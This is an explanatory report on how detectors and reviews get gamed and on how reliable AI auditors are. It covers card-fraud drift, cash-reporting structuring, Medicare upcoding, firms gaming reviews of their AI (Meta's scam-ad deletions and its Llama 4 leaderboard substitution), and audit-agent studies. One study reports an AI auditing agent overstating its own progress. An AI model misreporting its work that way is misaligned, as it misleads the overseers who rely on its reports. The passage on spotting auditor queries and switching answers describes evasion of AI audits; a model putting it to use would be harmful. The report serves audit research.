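In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues gave the first formal treatment of a classifier whose opponent adapts to it. They observed that data-mining methods assumed the data would not change in response to the classifier, which is false for spam, fraud and intrusion detection. At the time, the only remedy was to keep rebuilding the classifier by hand. They instead treated the problem as a game in which the opponent disguises its cases with as little effort as possible and the classifier is adjusted for the likely disguises.

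Suppose a card company checks every payment above $500. In its past data, 60 of the 200 payments above $500 were frauds, compared with 10 of the 1,000 payments between $450 and $500. Once the fraudsters learn the rule, they move those 60 payments to just below $500.

| Payment | Fraud rate in past data | Fraud rate after fraudsters adapt |
|---|---|---|
| $450 to $500 | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 70 of 1,060 (6.6%) |
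| Above $500 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0 of 140 (0%) |

A model trained on past data would keep checking 140 honest customers while treating the lower band as safe. Ordinary retraining would correct this only after complaints came in. With the game approach, the company works out in advance which frauds criminals would gain by moving to the lower band, and starts checking that band at once. In Dalvi and colleagues' tests on spam, a classifier built this way greatly outperformed one trained in the standard way.

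The fraudsters can adapt again after the company changes its rule. Like strategic classification, the approach also assumes that the company knows how much money or effort disguise takes and that the opponent knows the classifier perfectly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough to evade a classifier by sending it test cases. They found efficient ways to do this for simple classifiers that add up weighted features. Quick feedback therefore helps fraudsters, since each accepted or refused payment is a test case.

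### How fast detectors lose accuracy

Researchers use the term "drift" for a change over time in the data a fraud detector receives. Drift can come from fraudsters changing tactics or honest customers changing their habits, and both make the detector less accurate.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied more than 75 million online card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. To test the effect of a sudden change, they made ten data streams, each joining two months that were not consecutive. They measured the share of cards flagged each day that had really been defrauded. When the month changed, this share fell by 12.5% for a regularly retrained model that learned only from week-old labels, and by 7.7% for a system that also used investigators' fresh findings.

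Investigators checked only a hundred cards a day, and their recent findings helped most when the researchers trained one model on them and another on the late labels, then averaged the two scores. Combining all the data in one training set worked less well because the old payments vastly outnumbered the new. This may be somewhat encouraging for an AI regulator with few examiners, since a small number of recent, carefully checked cases offset more than a third of the loss. But the researchers created the sudden changes themselves, so the percentages do not show how quickly a detector gets worse in ordinary use.

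Newer studies report very different rates of decay. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested a detector that flags unusual payments without training on known frauds. Over four successive periods, a standard measure of how well it ranked frauds above honest payments fell by 46%, and retraining helped only a little. A model trained on known frauds showed no significant loss on the same data. Part of the 46% drop may have occurred because fraud became rarer, which automatically lowers the measure. The contrast is still a warning for regulators, because the detector that decayed resembles the newer US tax models that flag unusual returns without using audit results.

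*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) cites tests by Parreira and Prati on eleven datasets, in which measured performance fell as labels took longer to arrive.

In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested fraud detectors by replaying nine weeks of real payments from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Each system was told whether a payment was fraudulent only two weeks after it was made. In the eighth week, confirmed frauds jumped from 90 to 235, of which 206 belonged to one coordinated attack using small payments. A conventional model that they retrained periodically caught only 9.2 percentage points more of the attack than one they never updated. It still missed much of the attack because its last update came before the new pattern appeared.

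A large language model that had seen no labelled examples of the attack caught 38.4 points more of it than the model that was never updated. It did this by comparing each payment with the user's recent ones. This is encouraging for AI auditors, which will also meet tricks that are missing from their training data. However, the language model was 16.4 points worse on a group of high-value frauds until the researchers added rules derived from earlier mistakes. More importantly, the fraudsters in the recording were trying to get past the old detector and had no chance to learn what the language model would flag.

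Systems built on language models also get worse once opponents can respond. The Chinese online retailer JD.com uses one to write analyses of suspicious cases. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's human experts accept 82% of these analyses. Over a 90-day trial, changes in fraud tactics lowered the acceptance rate twice, and updating the system restored it both times. The rate measures whether experts agree with the analysis, so it would not reveal a fraud that both the software and the experts missed.

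Companies have automated the retraining that Dalvi and colleagues saw people do by hand, but they often decide when to retrain by rule of thumb. *When to Retrain* (2026) reports that teams retrain every night, after an alarm, or when somebody notices a problem, partly because there is little evidence that cleverer methods work better. A regulator would also have to budget for updating its AI auditor several times a year, since the version it tested before buying would soon be out of date.

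### Ten thousand dollars in cash

Fraud models change constantly, but one of the best-known financial screens in the United States has kept the same threshold since 1972. Banks must report any customer whose cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The rule is public and easy to avoid. Someone with $27,000 from selling drugs can deposit $9,000 on each of three days, and no single day triggers a report.

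The government responded with the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, which made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the money was honestly earned. This practice is known as structuring. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) describes two further measures. Since 1987, banks have had to add together a day's transactions that they know belong to the same person. They must also file a suspicious-activity report when a customer seems to be splitting deposits.

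Splitting a deposit to disguise it used to require only a few extra trips to the bank, but now it carries its own penalty. Prosecutors also don't have to prove where the money came from, which may be much harder than proving that someone split it on purpose. The drawback is that honest people can look guilty. A restaurant that takes in about $9,500 in cash every day produces the same pattern as a careful launderer, so the bank has to guess the owner's intentions.

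Banks have good reason to report when in doubt, because the government can fine them for missing a suspicious customer. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, received 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports, and imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties (FinCEN, *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

Law enforcement seems to use few of these reports. Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026), arguing for fewer reports, wrote that 4% of suspicious-activity reports lead to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Their figure comes from a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023, though some agencies also download the data and search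 it themselves.

The reports look more useful when measured by the share of investigations that involve them. FinCEN says that 11.7% of the criminal investigations the IRS opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a filing of this kind, nearly nine in ten of them with a suspicious-activity report. In 88.6% of the cases, the main suspect appeared in at least one filing. A report that everyone ignored for years may therefore still give investigators useful background on a suspect they found in another way. But the presence of a suspect's name in a database of millions of reports doesn't necessarily mean that a report helped solve the case.

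Neither way of counting shows what share of money laundering the system catches, since nobody knows how much goes unreported. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) called for better information on how effective the government's efforts are. AI could make this problem worse by making reports cheaper to write. Banks could then file more of them to protect themselves from fines, leaving the police with more to read.

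Inflation has also lowered the threshold's real value. The $10,000 set in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars, and GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A higher threshold would spare many honest customers from being reported, but it would also let launderers deposit more at a time without a report.

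### Medicare and the most profitable diagnosis

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis. A hospital can earn more by recording a more serious condition, a practice called upcoding. This is fraud if the patient doesn't have the condition, but doctors can legally look harder for genuine complications and record them all. Much upcoding falls between these two cases.

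In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, Dafny (2005) studied a 1988 reform that changed the prices for 43% of Medicare admissions. Hospitals, especially for-profit ones, responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. Dafny found little evidence that they treated those patients more intensively.

Private insurers that run Medicare plans have a similar incentive, because the government pays them more for sicker members. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimated that these members' risk scores were 6% to 16% higher than they would have been under traditional Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors. If the government pays $12,000 a year for a member with an average score, raising that score by 6% to 16% earns the insurer another $720 to $1,920. The estimate includes more thorough coding as well as false coding, because some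 of the additional diagnoses are real conditions that would have gone unrecorded under traditional Medicare.

This kind of gaming is hard to screen for because each record may be defensible. An examiner who opens one patient's file may find a real but trivial diagnosis. Researchers have to compare many patients across hospitals, plans or years to detect the pattern, much as Zou needed thousands of days of data to detect the timing of pollution warnings.

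Audits can still work very well. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) studied a large Medicare programme that looked for unnecessary care rather than upcoding. Each dollar spent on monitoring saved the government $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped providing because they expected audits, not from money reclaimed for past care. Shi found no evidence that patients' health suffered when they went without this care.

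An agency that judged such audits only by the money they recovered would badly underestimate their value. Hospitals also responded by buying technology to assess whether care was medically necessary, and Shi found that their extra administrative costs were mostly upfront. The hospitals seem to have used this technology largely to comply. The savings are a reason not to assume that every response to an audit is gaming, although Medicare had the advantage of seeing directly whether hospitals billed for less care.

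Medicare has since turned to AI to check private plans. In May 2025, its administrators announced that software would review medical records and flag unsupported diagnoses. They planned to audit all of the roughly 550 eligible plans every year instead of about 60, and to have about 2,000 human coders, up from 40, verify the flags.

### Why fraud detection pays, and whether AI auditing would

A shop can tolerate an imperfect detector because it can price both kinds of mistake. Butler and colleagues derive a rule for when to investigate an order. Let v be the price of the order, m the profit margin, d the share of the price lost if the order is a fraud, c the cost of an investigation, and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. The shop should investigate when the probability of fraud is above

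1 − (vd − c) / (v(m + d) + f).

If a shop earns a 10% margin on a good order, loses 90% of the value of a fraudulent one, spends $10 on an investigation and puts the cost of annoying a good customer at $20, it should investigate a $500 order when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $50 order only when the chance is above 50%. When fraudsters adapt, the shop sees its losses rise and can work out how much a better detector would be worth. It also finds out about most frauds eventually, and it sees enough of them to learn from its mistakes.

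AI harms differ greatly in how far they meet these conditions.

| Harm from an AI system | Can someone put a price on it? | Does the truth arrive? | Are there many cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot wrongly refuses refunds | Yes | Usually, if customers complain | Yes |
| Hiring software rejects qualified women | Partly | Rarely for any one applicant | Yes |
| A hospital's triage assistant misses serious illness | Partly | Often, but late | Yes, in large hospitals |
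| A model helps somebody make a biological weapon | Hardly | Perhaps only after an attack | No |

Financial losses encourage updates only if they fall on whoever runs the detector. A card company that lets its model go out of date pays for the resulting fraud, and Medicare pays for the unnecessary care its detector misses. If hiring software rejects good applicants because they are women, the applicants bear most of the loss, and the employer may not notice its own share. A fine can shift some of the cost to the employer, but only after somebody detects the breach. The regulator loses no money if its AI auditor misses the problem, so it would need another reason to keep paying for updates.

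Card fraud is discovered because millions of people read their statements and want their money back. The chatbot's customers may be almost as helpful, since they know what they paid and can complain to a regulator if the shop ignores them. A rejected job applicant sees only her own result and can't tell whether a fair system would have hired her. Regulators could estimate the bias by comparing thousands of applicants, but they would have to start that investigation themselves. The triage assistant is in between, because a missed illness often shows up later in medical records that the hospital holds.

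The number of cases an auditor can learn from depends on whether it counts deployments or decisions. A regulator with 10,000 deployments and 200 breaches has far fewer examples than a card company, and the breaches may have little in common. But one lender's model may make 50,000 decisions a year, and an auditor can learn a lot from those if it gets the outcomes. The number of deployments can also be misleading, because if 2,000 firms use the same underlying model, a fault that the AI auditor overlooks in one may be present in all of them. By contrast, a card company that misses one fraudulent $100 payment usually loses $100.

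Almost nothing learned from card fraud applies to the rarest and worst harms. The 206 frauds at Coinbase were small, and each one could help improve the next version of the detector. A developer whose model has never helped anyone build a weapon has no such cases to train on, and the first would be too harmful for the developer or its auditor to wait for and learn from.

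## How have firms already gamed reviews of their algorithms and AI systems?

A company under review often has considerable control over the review. It may be able to see the reviewer's searches, decide for itself whether a rule applies to it, write the reports the reviewer reads, or choose which version of a product gets tested. A handful of public cases involve each kind of control, and the evidence of gaming is much stronger in some than in others.

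In the table, "documented intent" means a company's own records or statements show that it set out to change the result. "Plausible gaming" means the company had a motive and an opportunity, but an innocent explanation also fits. "Discretion" means the company made a choice the rules left open.

| Case | What the company controlled | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads in Japan | What regulators' searches would find | Documented intent |
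| Hiring software in New York City | Whether the law applied to it | Mostly discretion |
| Content moderation reports in the EU | What it told the regulator | Plausible gaming at most |
| Private tests on a chatbot leaderboard | Which results became public | Discretion |
| Llama 4 on the same leaderboard | Which model it submitted | Documented intent, partly disclosed |

Five cases are far too few to show how common gaming is, and at least three of them involve Meta. The first is public only because journalists obtained internal documents. If a company games a review successfully and keeps its documents private, the case won't be counted. None of the reviewers in these five cases was an AI auditor.

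### Deleting what regulators search for

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets anyone search its platforms' ads in a public database called the Ad Library. In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching it for scams such as fake investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which would probably reduce fraud but would also cost it revenue. *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), Interaksyon's republication of a December 2025 Reuters investigation, describes Meta's response using internal company documents.

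Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. According to the documents, the aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Staff also wrote about managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, or how common they appeared to be.

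Within a few months, a memo reported that the team had found fewer than 100 such ads in the past week and none in the past four days. It also cited an interview in which Kobayashi, a prominent legislator, said that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not require advertiser verification. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) write in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that the deletions let Meta avoid a crackdown, but this is hard to establish because the Japanese ministry declined to comment and may have had other reasons for holding back.

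Meta added the method to what staff called a "general global playbook", which it has used in markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff compiled a long list of keywords for each country, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". The playbook also includes a plan for delaying laws that require advertiser verification. Under the plan, Meta would offer a voluntary scheme a year before it expects such a law and ask for time to see whether the scheme works. Six months later it would verify only new and risky advertisers, and if the law still comes, it would ask for an extension.

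Two changes to the library made search results look cleaner. Searches now show only active ads by default, so ads that Meta has already blocked no longer appear. Meta's systems also recheck any ad that turns up in a new search and remove it if it breaks the rules. This recheck may matter more than the keyword lists, because it works even when Meta has not predicted the search. It also means that ads found by regulators get a second check that ads seen only by their victims may not get.

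Whether a firm complies or disguises a breach depends on what each costs. In the documents, Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Running searches and deleting the results must cost far less.

By contrast, Meta's staff calculated that fines in Taiwan would exceed all its profits there. The government had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser, so Meta rushed to verify its advertisers. But when it blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its systems showed their ads more often in other countries, much as the Chilean fish vendors seem to have sold their hake in markets that inspectors weren't visiting.

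### Fewer scams, or just fewer in the search results?

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the deletions were not misleading. The ads also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram, so he argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater" because the library no longer gave an accurate picture of Meta's ads.

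Both men could be right. Suppose 500,000 ads are running in a country, 10,000 of them are scams, and 1,000 of the scams contain a word that regulators search for. The table compares deleting only those 1,000 ads with improving the filters enough to remove 90% of all scams.

| | Before | Delete what the searches find | Improve the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam ads that regulators' searches return | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
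| Other scam ads | 9,000 | 9,000 | 900 |
| All scam ads | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

Deleting the search results reduces the number of scams on the platform, as Stone said, but only by a tenth. Improving the filters removes nine times as many scams, but deleting the search results looks better to a regulator who relies on the searches.

The most useful evidence would be a random sample of the ads that people in Japan saw before and after the campaign, checked by someone outside Meta. In the example, a sample of 2,000 ads would contain about 40 scams before the campaign. Afterward, it would contain 36 if Meta had only deleted the search results, or four if it had improved its filters. An easier test would compare search results for words regulators had used with results for words they had never tried, since better filters should reduce scams in both. The researchers would do best to collect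 the ads from volunteers' phones, because searching for them in the library would trigger the second check.

Meta may already have figures that would help settle the question. Another Reuters investigation, from November 2025, cites a December 2024 company document estimating that users worldwide saw 15 billion high-risk scam ads a day. Monthly estimates for Japan would show whether the total there fell along with the search results. In October 2024, executives also proposed concentrating enforcement on countries where they feared regulation was coming soon. If Meta treated Japan this way, scams there might really have fallen for as long as the threat of regulation lasted.

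Japanese police recorded 9,538 investment scams conducted through social media in 2025, up 48.7% on the year before, according to BrokersView's *Japan’s 2025 Fraud Crisis Exposes Risks of Social Media Hype* (2026). This is an outcome measure that Meta can't edit, and the increase counts against Stone's argument. But the total doesn't separate scams that began with Meta's ads from those on other platforms or those that began with a private message. The fall in user reports is also weak evidence, because users may stop reporting scams if nothing happens. A Meta document from 2023, described in the November investigation, indicates that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters messaging people.

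European regulators have since used broader evidence. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, which EU users had seen billions of times. The Commission drew on Meta's answers, public evidence from outside the company, and complaints received from Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The announcement does not mention the Ad Library searches, and the preliminary finding concerns poor risk assessment and weak safeguards, not deception.

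Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had taken down 159 million ads in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). But the number of removals doesn't show how many scams remain, and it can rise because scammers are posting more.

The evidence that the Japanese campaign was gaming is what the staff wrote about their aims. They wanted to change what regulators saw, and they chose which ads to delete with that in mind. They may have had other aims as well, and Stone has said that the documents in the November investigation present a selective view. Some of the campaign was also ordinary compliance, since regulators wanted scam ads deleted.

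A company can watch an auditor's questions to its AI system in much the same way, because they arrive on its own servers. Godinot and colleagues calculated how few answers the company would need to change to pass. Suppose an auditor sends a lender's model 400 loan applications, half from men and half from women, and the model approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. If the auditor allows a gap of five percentage points, the lender can pass by switching ten of the women's refusals to approvals, and go on treating real customers as before. The calculation is not evidence that any lender has done this.

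### Deciding whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial AI software. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose candidates must hire an outside auditor, publish the audit's results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.70. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination.

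Very few employers published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, identified only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

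An employer can avoid the law by deciding that its software isn't covered. The law covers tools that "substantially assist" or replace human judgement, meaning that their output must be the main reason for a decision. Groves knew of no hiring system on the market that fully replaces human judgement, so whether the law applies depends almost entirely on how an employer interprets "substantially assist". If a program ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50, the employer can say that the recruiter made the decisions, even though the ranking ruled out the other 950 applicants.

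An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, uses no such software, or has decided that its software falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". As a result, nobody can use public information to estimate the rate of breaches.

Groves drew on about fifteen interviews with auditors and other experts, and called the definition "narrow and gameable". One interviewee, whose company offers a "pre-audit" service, blamed heavy lobbying by large employment companies for narrowing the law's scope. During the drafting, the duty to undergo an audit also moved from the software vendors to the employers who use their products. Lobbying, though, is an attempt to change a rule rather than to game an existing one. No employer is known to have rearranged its hiring to escape the law.

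The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. The law requires employers to publish the results but not to stop using a biased tool. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.70 would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the employer for discrimination, while publishing a ratio of 0.95 carries little risk. If employers with low ratios more often decide that the law doesn't apply to them, the public sees mostly good results, however biased the software in use is. Fines start at no more than $500 and can accumulate daily, but only if the city notices the breach.

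In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had checked 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

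The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. This may be partly because complaining was difficult. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's information line about hiring software did not reach the right department. Even if the line had worked, applicants who didn't know that software had rejected them would have had no reason to call.

The department missed potential breaches that other people could find by looking at the same companies, so companies did not have to fool it. Software could probably search websites more thoroughly than the department did and repeat the search every month. But it still couldn't establish from a website how much weight a recruiter gives a score, which determines whether the law applies.

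The law did produce a standard bias test, and auditors told Groves that it had led some companies to adopt wider safeguards. But newer laws leave similar loopholes. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose system is on the high-risk list can avoid most of the requirements by concluding that its particular use poses no significant risk.

### Companies that report on themselves

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms must file a report in a public database each time they remove or restrict content. Each report includes what the platform did, on what grounds, and whether it used automation. In theory, this gives a regulator millions of uniform reports that an AI auditor could process.

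Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci tested the quality of that data in *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database* (2025). They analysed all 353 million reports that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the platforms with one another and checked the database against the companies' separate transparency reports.

Much of the data was inconsistent, and X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. The platforms only partly followed the database's intended structure. But the researchers also found that the structure did not suit everything the platforms had to report, so it was partly at fault. The study covers the first three months of a new system, when mistakes were especially likely.

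Inconsistent figures don't prove that a firm meant to mislead. Suppose a platform tells the database that people made all its moderation decisions, but writes in its annual report that software made half of them. The platform might be hiding its use of automation. Equally, one team might count a decision as human if anyone could have reviewed it, while another counts it only if somebody did. The regulator learns that at least one of the figures is unreliable, but not why.

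The direction of the errors would be better evidence. If they are accidental, about as many should make the company look worse as make it look better, unless the form itself biases them in one direction. Accident is a much less likely explanation if nearly all the errors help the company and they are larger where it has more to lose. Researchers used similar reasoning to study German banks, whose models underestimated risk most at the banks with the most to gain.

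Academics who depend on a company's cooperation have run into similar difficulties. Godinot and colleagues mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice. In other cases, researchers waited repeatedly for data that companies had promised, or received data with errors that undermined their published work. All this made the companies harder to study, but carelessness or ordinary product changes could explain much of it. An AI auditor that reads only what the company supplies would have the same trouble, however fast it works.

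### Choosing which model to submit

Chatbot Arena, a public website, became one of the most influential rankings of AI models. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time. Participation was voluntary, but a high rank brought valuable publicity.

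The leaderboard site Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., April 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes competing models and so had an interest in the result.

Choosing the best of many test results raises a score even if all the versions tested are equally good. Suppose all 27 versions deserve a score of 1,300, but chance in the voting typically moves each result about 10 points up or down. On average, the highest result will be about 1,320, and the developer can publish that figure without having improved anything.

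To see how much chance mattered, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, and the copies finished 17 points apart. The inflation should shrink as a released model collects new votes. If the 27 versions differed, picking the best one would partly be ordinary product development. The site's operators rejected the charge of unfairness and invited all developers to submit more models for testing. The rules allowed private testing, but people reading the ranking couldn't tell how many attempts a developer had made to get a score.

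Meta went further when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It advertised a score of 1,417 for one of the models, Maverick, which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release, as it acknowledged in small print. When the site ranked the version that people could download, it came 32nd.

The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun did not run the Llama 4 team, but Meta's own description of the experimental version supports much of what he said.

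The operators updated their policies within days and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could read the answers that voters had judged. Newer models have since replaced Llama 4. The site has also become a company that sells evaluation services to model developers, so it has some reason to keep them happy, like an auditor chosen by the firm it audits.

An auditor working for a regulator could face the same substitution. If a developer hands over a version prepared for the test, even accurate results will describe a product that no customer uses. In Meta's case, people could discover the difference by downloading the released model and comparing it with the one on the leaderboard. Most companies that deploy AI keep the model on their own or a supplier's servers, where an outsider can't easily check which version is running.

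## How reliable are AI auditors when nobody is trying to fool them?

An AI auditor can reach the wrong conclusion even when a firm hands over the right model and complete, honest records. In two 2026 studies that compared AI auditors with people, most of the problems the AI auditors reported were real, but they missed between a quarter and a third of the problems that people had found.

### From a rule to a finding

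Suppose a regulator wants to know whether banks' chatbots tell unhappy customers how to complain. An examiner gives the AI auditor the rule and access to one bank's chatbot. The auditor then works through five steps and can make a mistake at any of them.

| Step | In this example | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the rule | Decide what counts as telling a customer how to complain | It accepts a link to a general help page |
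| Plan the tests | Write 200 conversations with unhappy customers | It writes all of them in fluent English |
| Collect evidence | Hold the conversations, or read logs of real ones | A login screen stops it halfway |
| Judge the evidence | Decide which conversations break the rule | It overlooks advice given ten messages earlier |
| Write the finding | Report the failures with quotations | It gives a reason that the conversation doesn't support |

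A separate model, known as an LLM judge, often does the judging, which is one of the audit's five steps. If each step goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole audit goes right only 77% of the time. A study that tests only the judging will therefore make AI auditors look better than they are.

### Checking 456 websites for $0.52 each

California law gives people the right to ask a company what personal data it holds about them. Data brokers, which collect and sell such data, must offer a way to ask, but some make it difficult. A website might demand a government ID, or give contradictory instructions on different pages. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could find these obstructive or misleading designs, known as dark patterns.

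Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, visited the websites of 456 registered brokers. On each site, it looked for the request form, worked through it without submitting anything, and reported which of eight dark patterns it had seen. It finished on 81% of the sites, at an average cost of about $0.52 per site. At that price, a regulator could check 10,000 similar sites for about $5,200.

The agent overstated its progress. On a random sample of 100 sites, it reported finishing 95%, but a stricter check put the figure at 87%. In some cases it had stopped partway through a form. Across all the sites, crashes and timeouts caused 27% of the failures, and security measures such as CAPTCHAs, which the researchers chose not to evade, caused another 26%. A regulator could order firms to let its agent in, which might raise the completion rate to about 86%.

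To measure accuracy, the researchers had people label the dark patterns on the same 100 sites. The table shows how well the agent's reports matched those labels on the sites it completed. Each row adds to the instructions in the row above.

| Instructions to the agent | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the dark patterns | 60% | 61% |
| Plus: act as a regulatory auditor | 73% | 50% |
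| Plus: example cases | 74% | 80% |
| Plus: reason step by step | 74% | 88% |

Telling the model to act as an auditor made it report more dark patterns, but half of its reports were then wrong. Adding the example cases removed most of these errors. Step-by-step reasoning improved the results further, but that gain could be due to chance. Many of the examples came from the same 100 sites, so the agent would probably do somewhat worse on unfamiliar sites. But developers have since released much stronger models than GPT-5.

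With the best instructions, 86.7% of the agent's judgements were correct, but an agent that never reported anything would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The agent found nothing on the sites it failed to complete. If those sites were like the rest, it found about 65% of the dark patterns in the sample.

The agent caught 91% of the dark patterns that added unnecessary steps, which are usually visible on one page, but only about 40% of those that hid information users needed. To notice the missing information, it had to open collapsed sections and remember what earlier pages had left out.

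The human labels were also imperfect. Two people who independently labelled 20 sites had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussing their differences, they scored 0.74 on another 20 sites. Some of the agent's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements, for example about whether a demand for identification is excessive.

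### Finding faults that nobody has listed

A regulator usually has no complete list of true faults to check an AI auditor's findings against. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They built an AI auditor to check benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to test AI models. A task is faulty if, for example, its marking scheme rejects a correct answer. The auditor examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks.

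Reviewers checked 56 of the major faults by hand and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% if partly correct findings count. Estimating what the auditor had missed was harder. The maintainers of one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had independently proposed fixes for 21 faults. The auditor found 14 of these and part of another three. It also reported faults that those fixes did not cover, and the researchers confirmed eight of the 11 they checked. The maintainers and the auditor had each missed real faults, so a regulator would find more by using both people and AI.

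Planting known faults in a test copy of a deployment would show exactly what share of them an AI auditor catches, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

The auditor's findings depended heavily on what it could read. Wang and colleagues ran it on eight benchmarks, once with the task files alone and once with records of AI agents attempting the tasks. On average, only 53% of the major faults it identified with the records also counted as major when it read just the files. An AI auditor that sees a firm's documents but not its logs could likewise miss many serious problems.

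Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate of reported major faults, at 42.2%. Their tasks are often more complicated to mark than a maths problem with one right answer. A regulator that gives its AI auditor ready-made safety tests may therefore get wrong results even if the auditor follows its instructions perfectly.

### Rules about the order of events

Many rules for AI systems concern the order of events. A bank might require its AI agent to get human approval before making any transfer above $10,000. An LLM judge can read the agent's log and decide whether the agent followed this rule, but *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) found a more reliable method. A language model labels what happens at each step, such as "approval given" or "large transfer", and an ordinary program applies the rule to the labels.

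Suppose the approval comes at step 12 of a log and the transfer at step 870. The judge has to connect two entries 858 steps apart, while the program only has to record whether an approval has occurred.

The researchers compared the two methods on logs of AI agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and took scientific measurements in simulated worlds. Small models that labelled steps for the program did better than the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges a perfect list of labels didn't reliably help, so their main difficulty was keeping track of events over time rather than recognising them.

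In a separate test with invented logs, models had to decide whether one event occurred and another followed it. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart. The leading models could handle a simple rule with events up to 1,000 steps apart, but became less accurate when the rule was complicated.

These results partly reflect the models' lack of tools, whereas a current AI auditor could write its own program to check a log. The labelling method requires someone to turn the rule into a precise formula, which is very difficult for a rule such as "treat customers fairly". Labelling errors are also a problem. A model that mislabels 1% of the steps in a 900-step log makes nine errors, any of which might hide a breach or create a false one.

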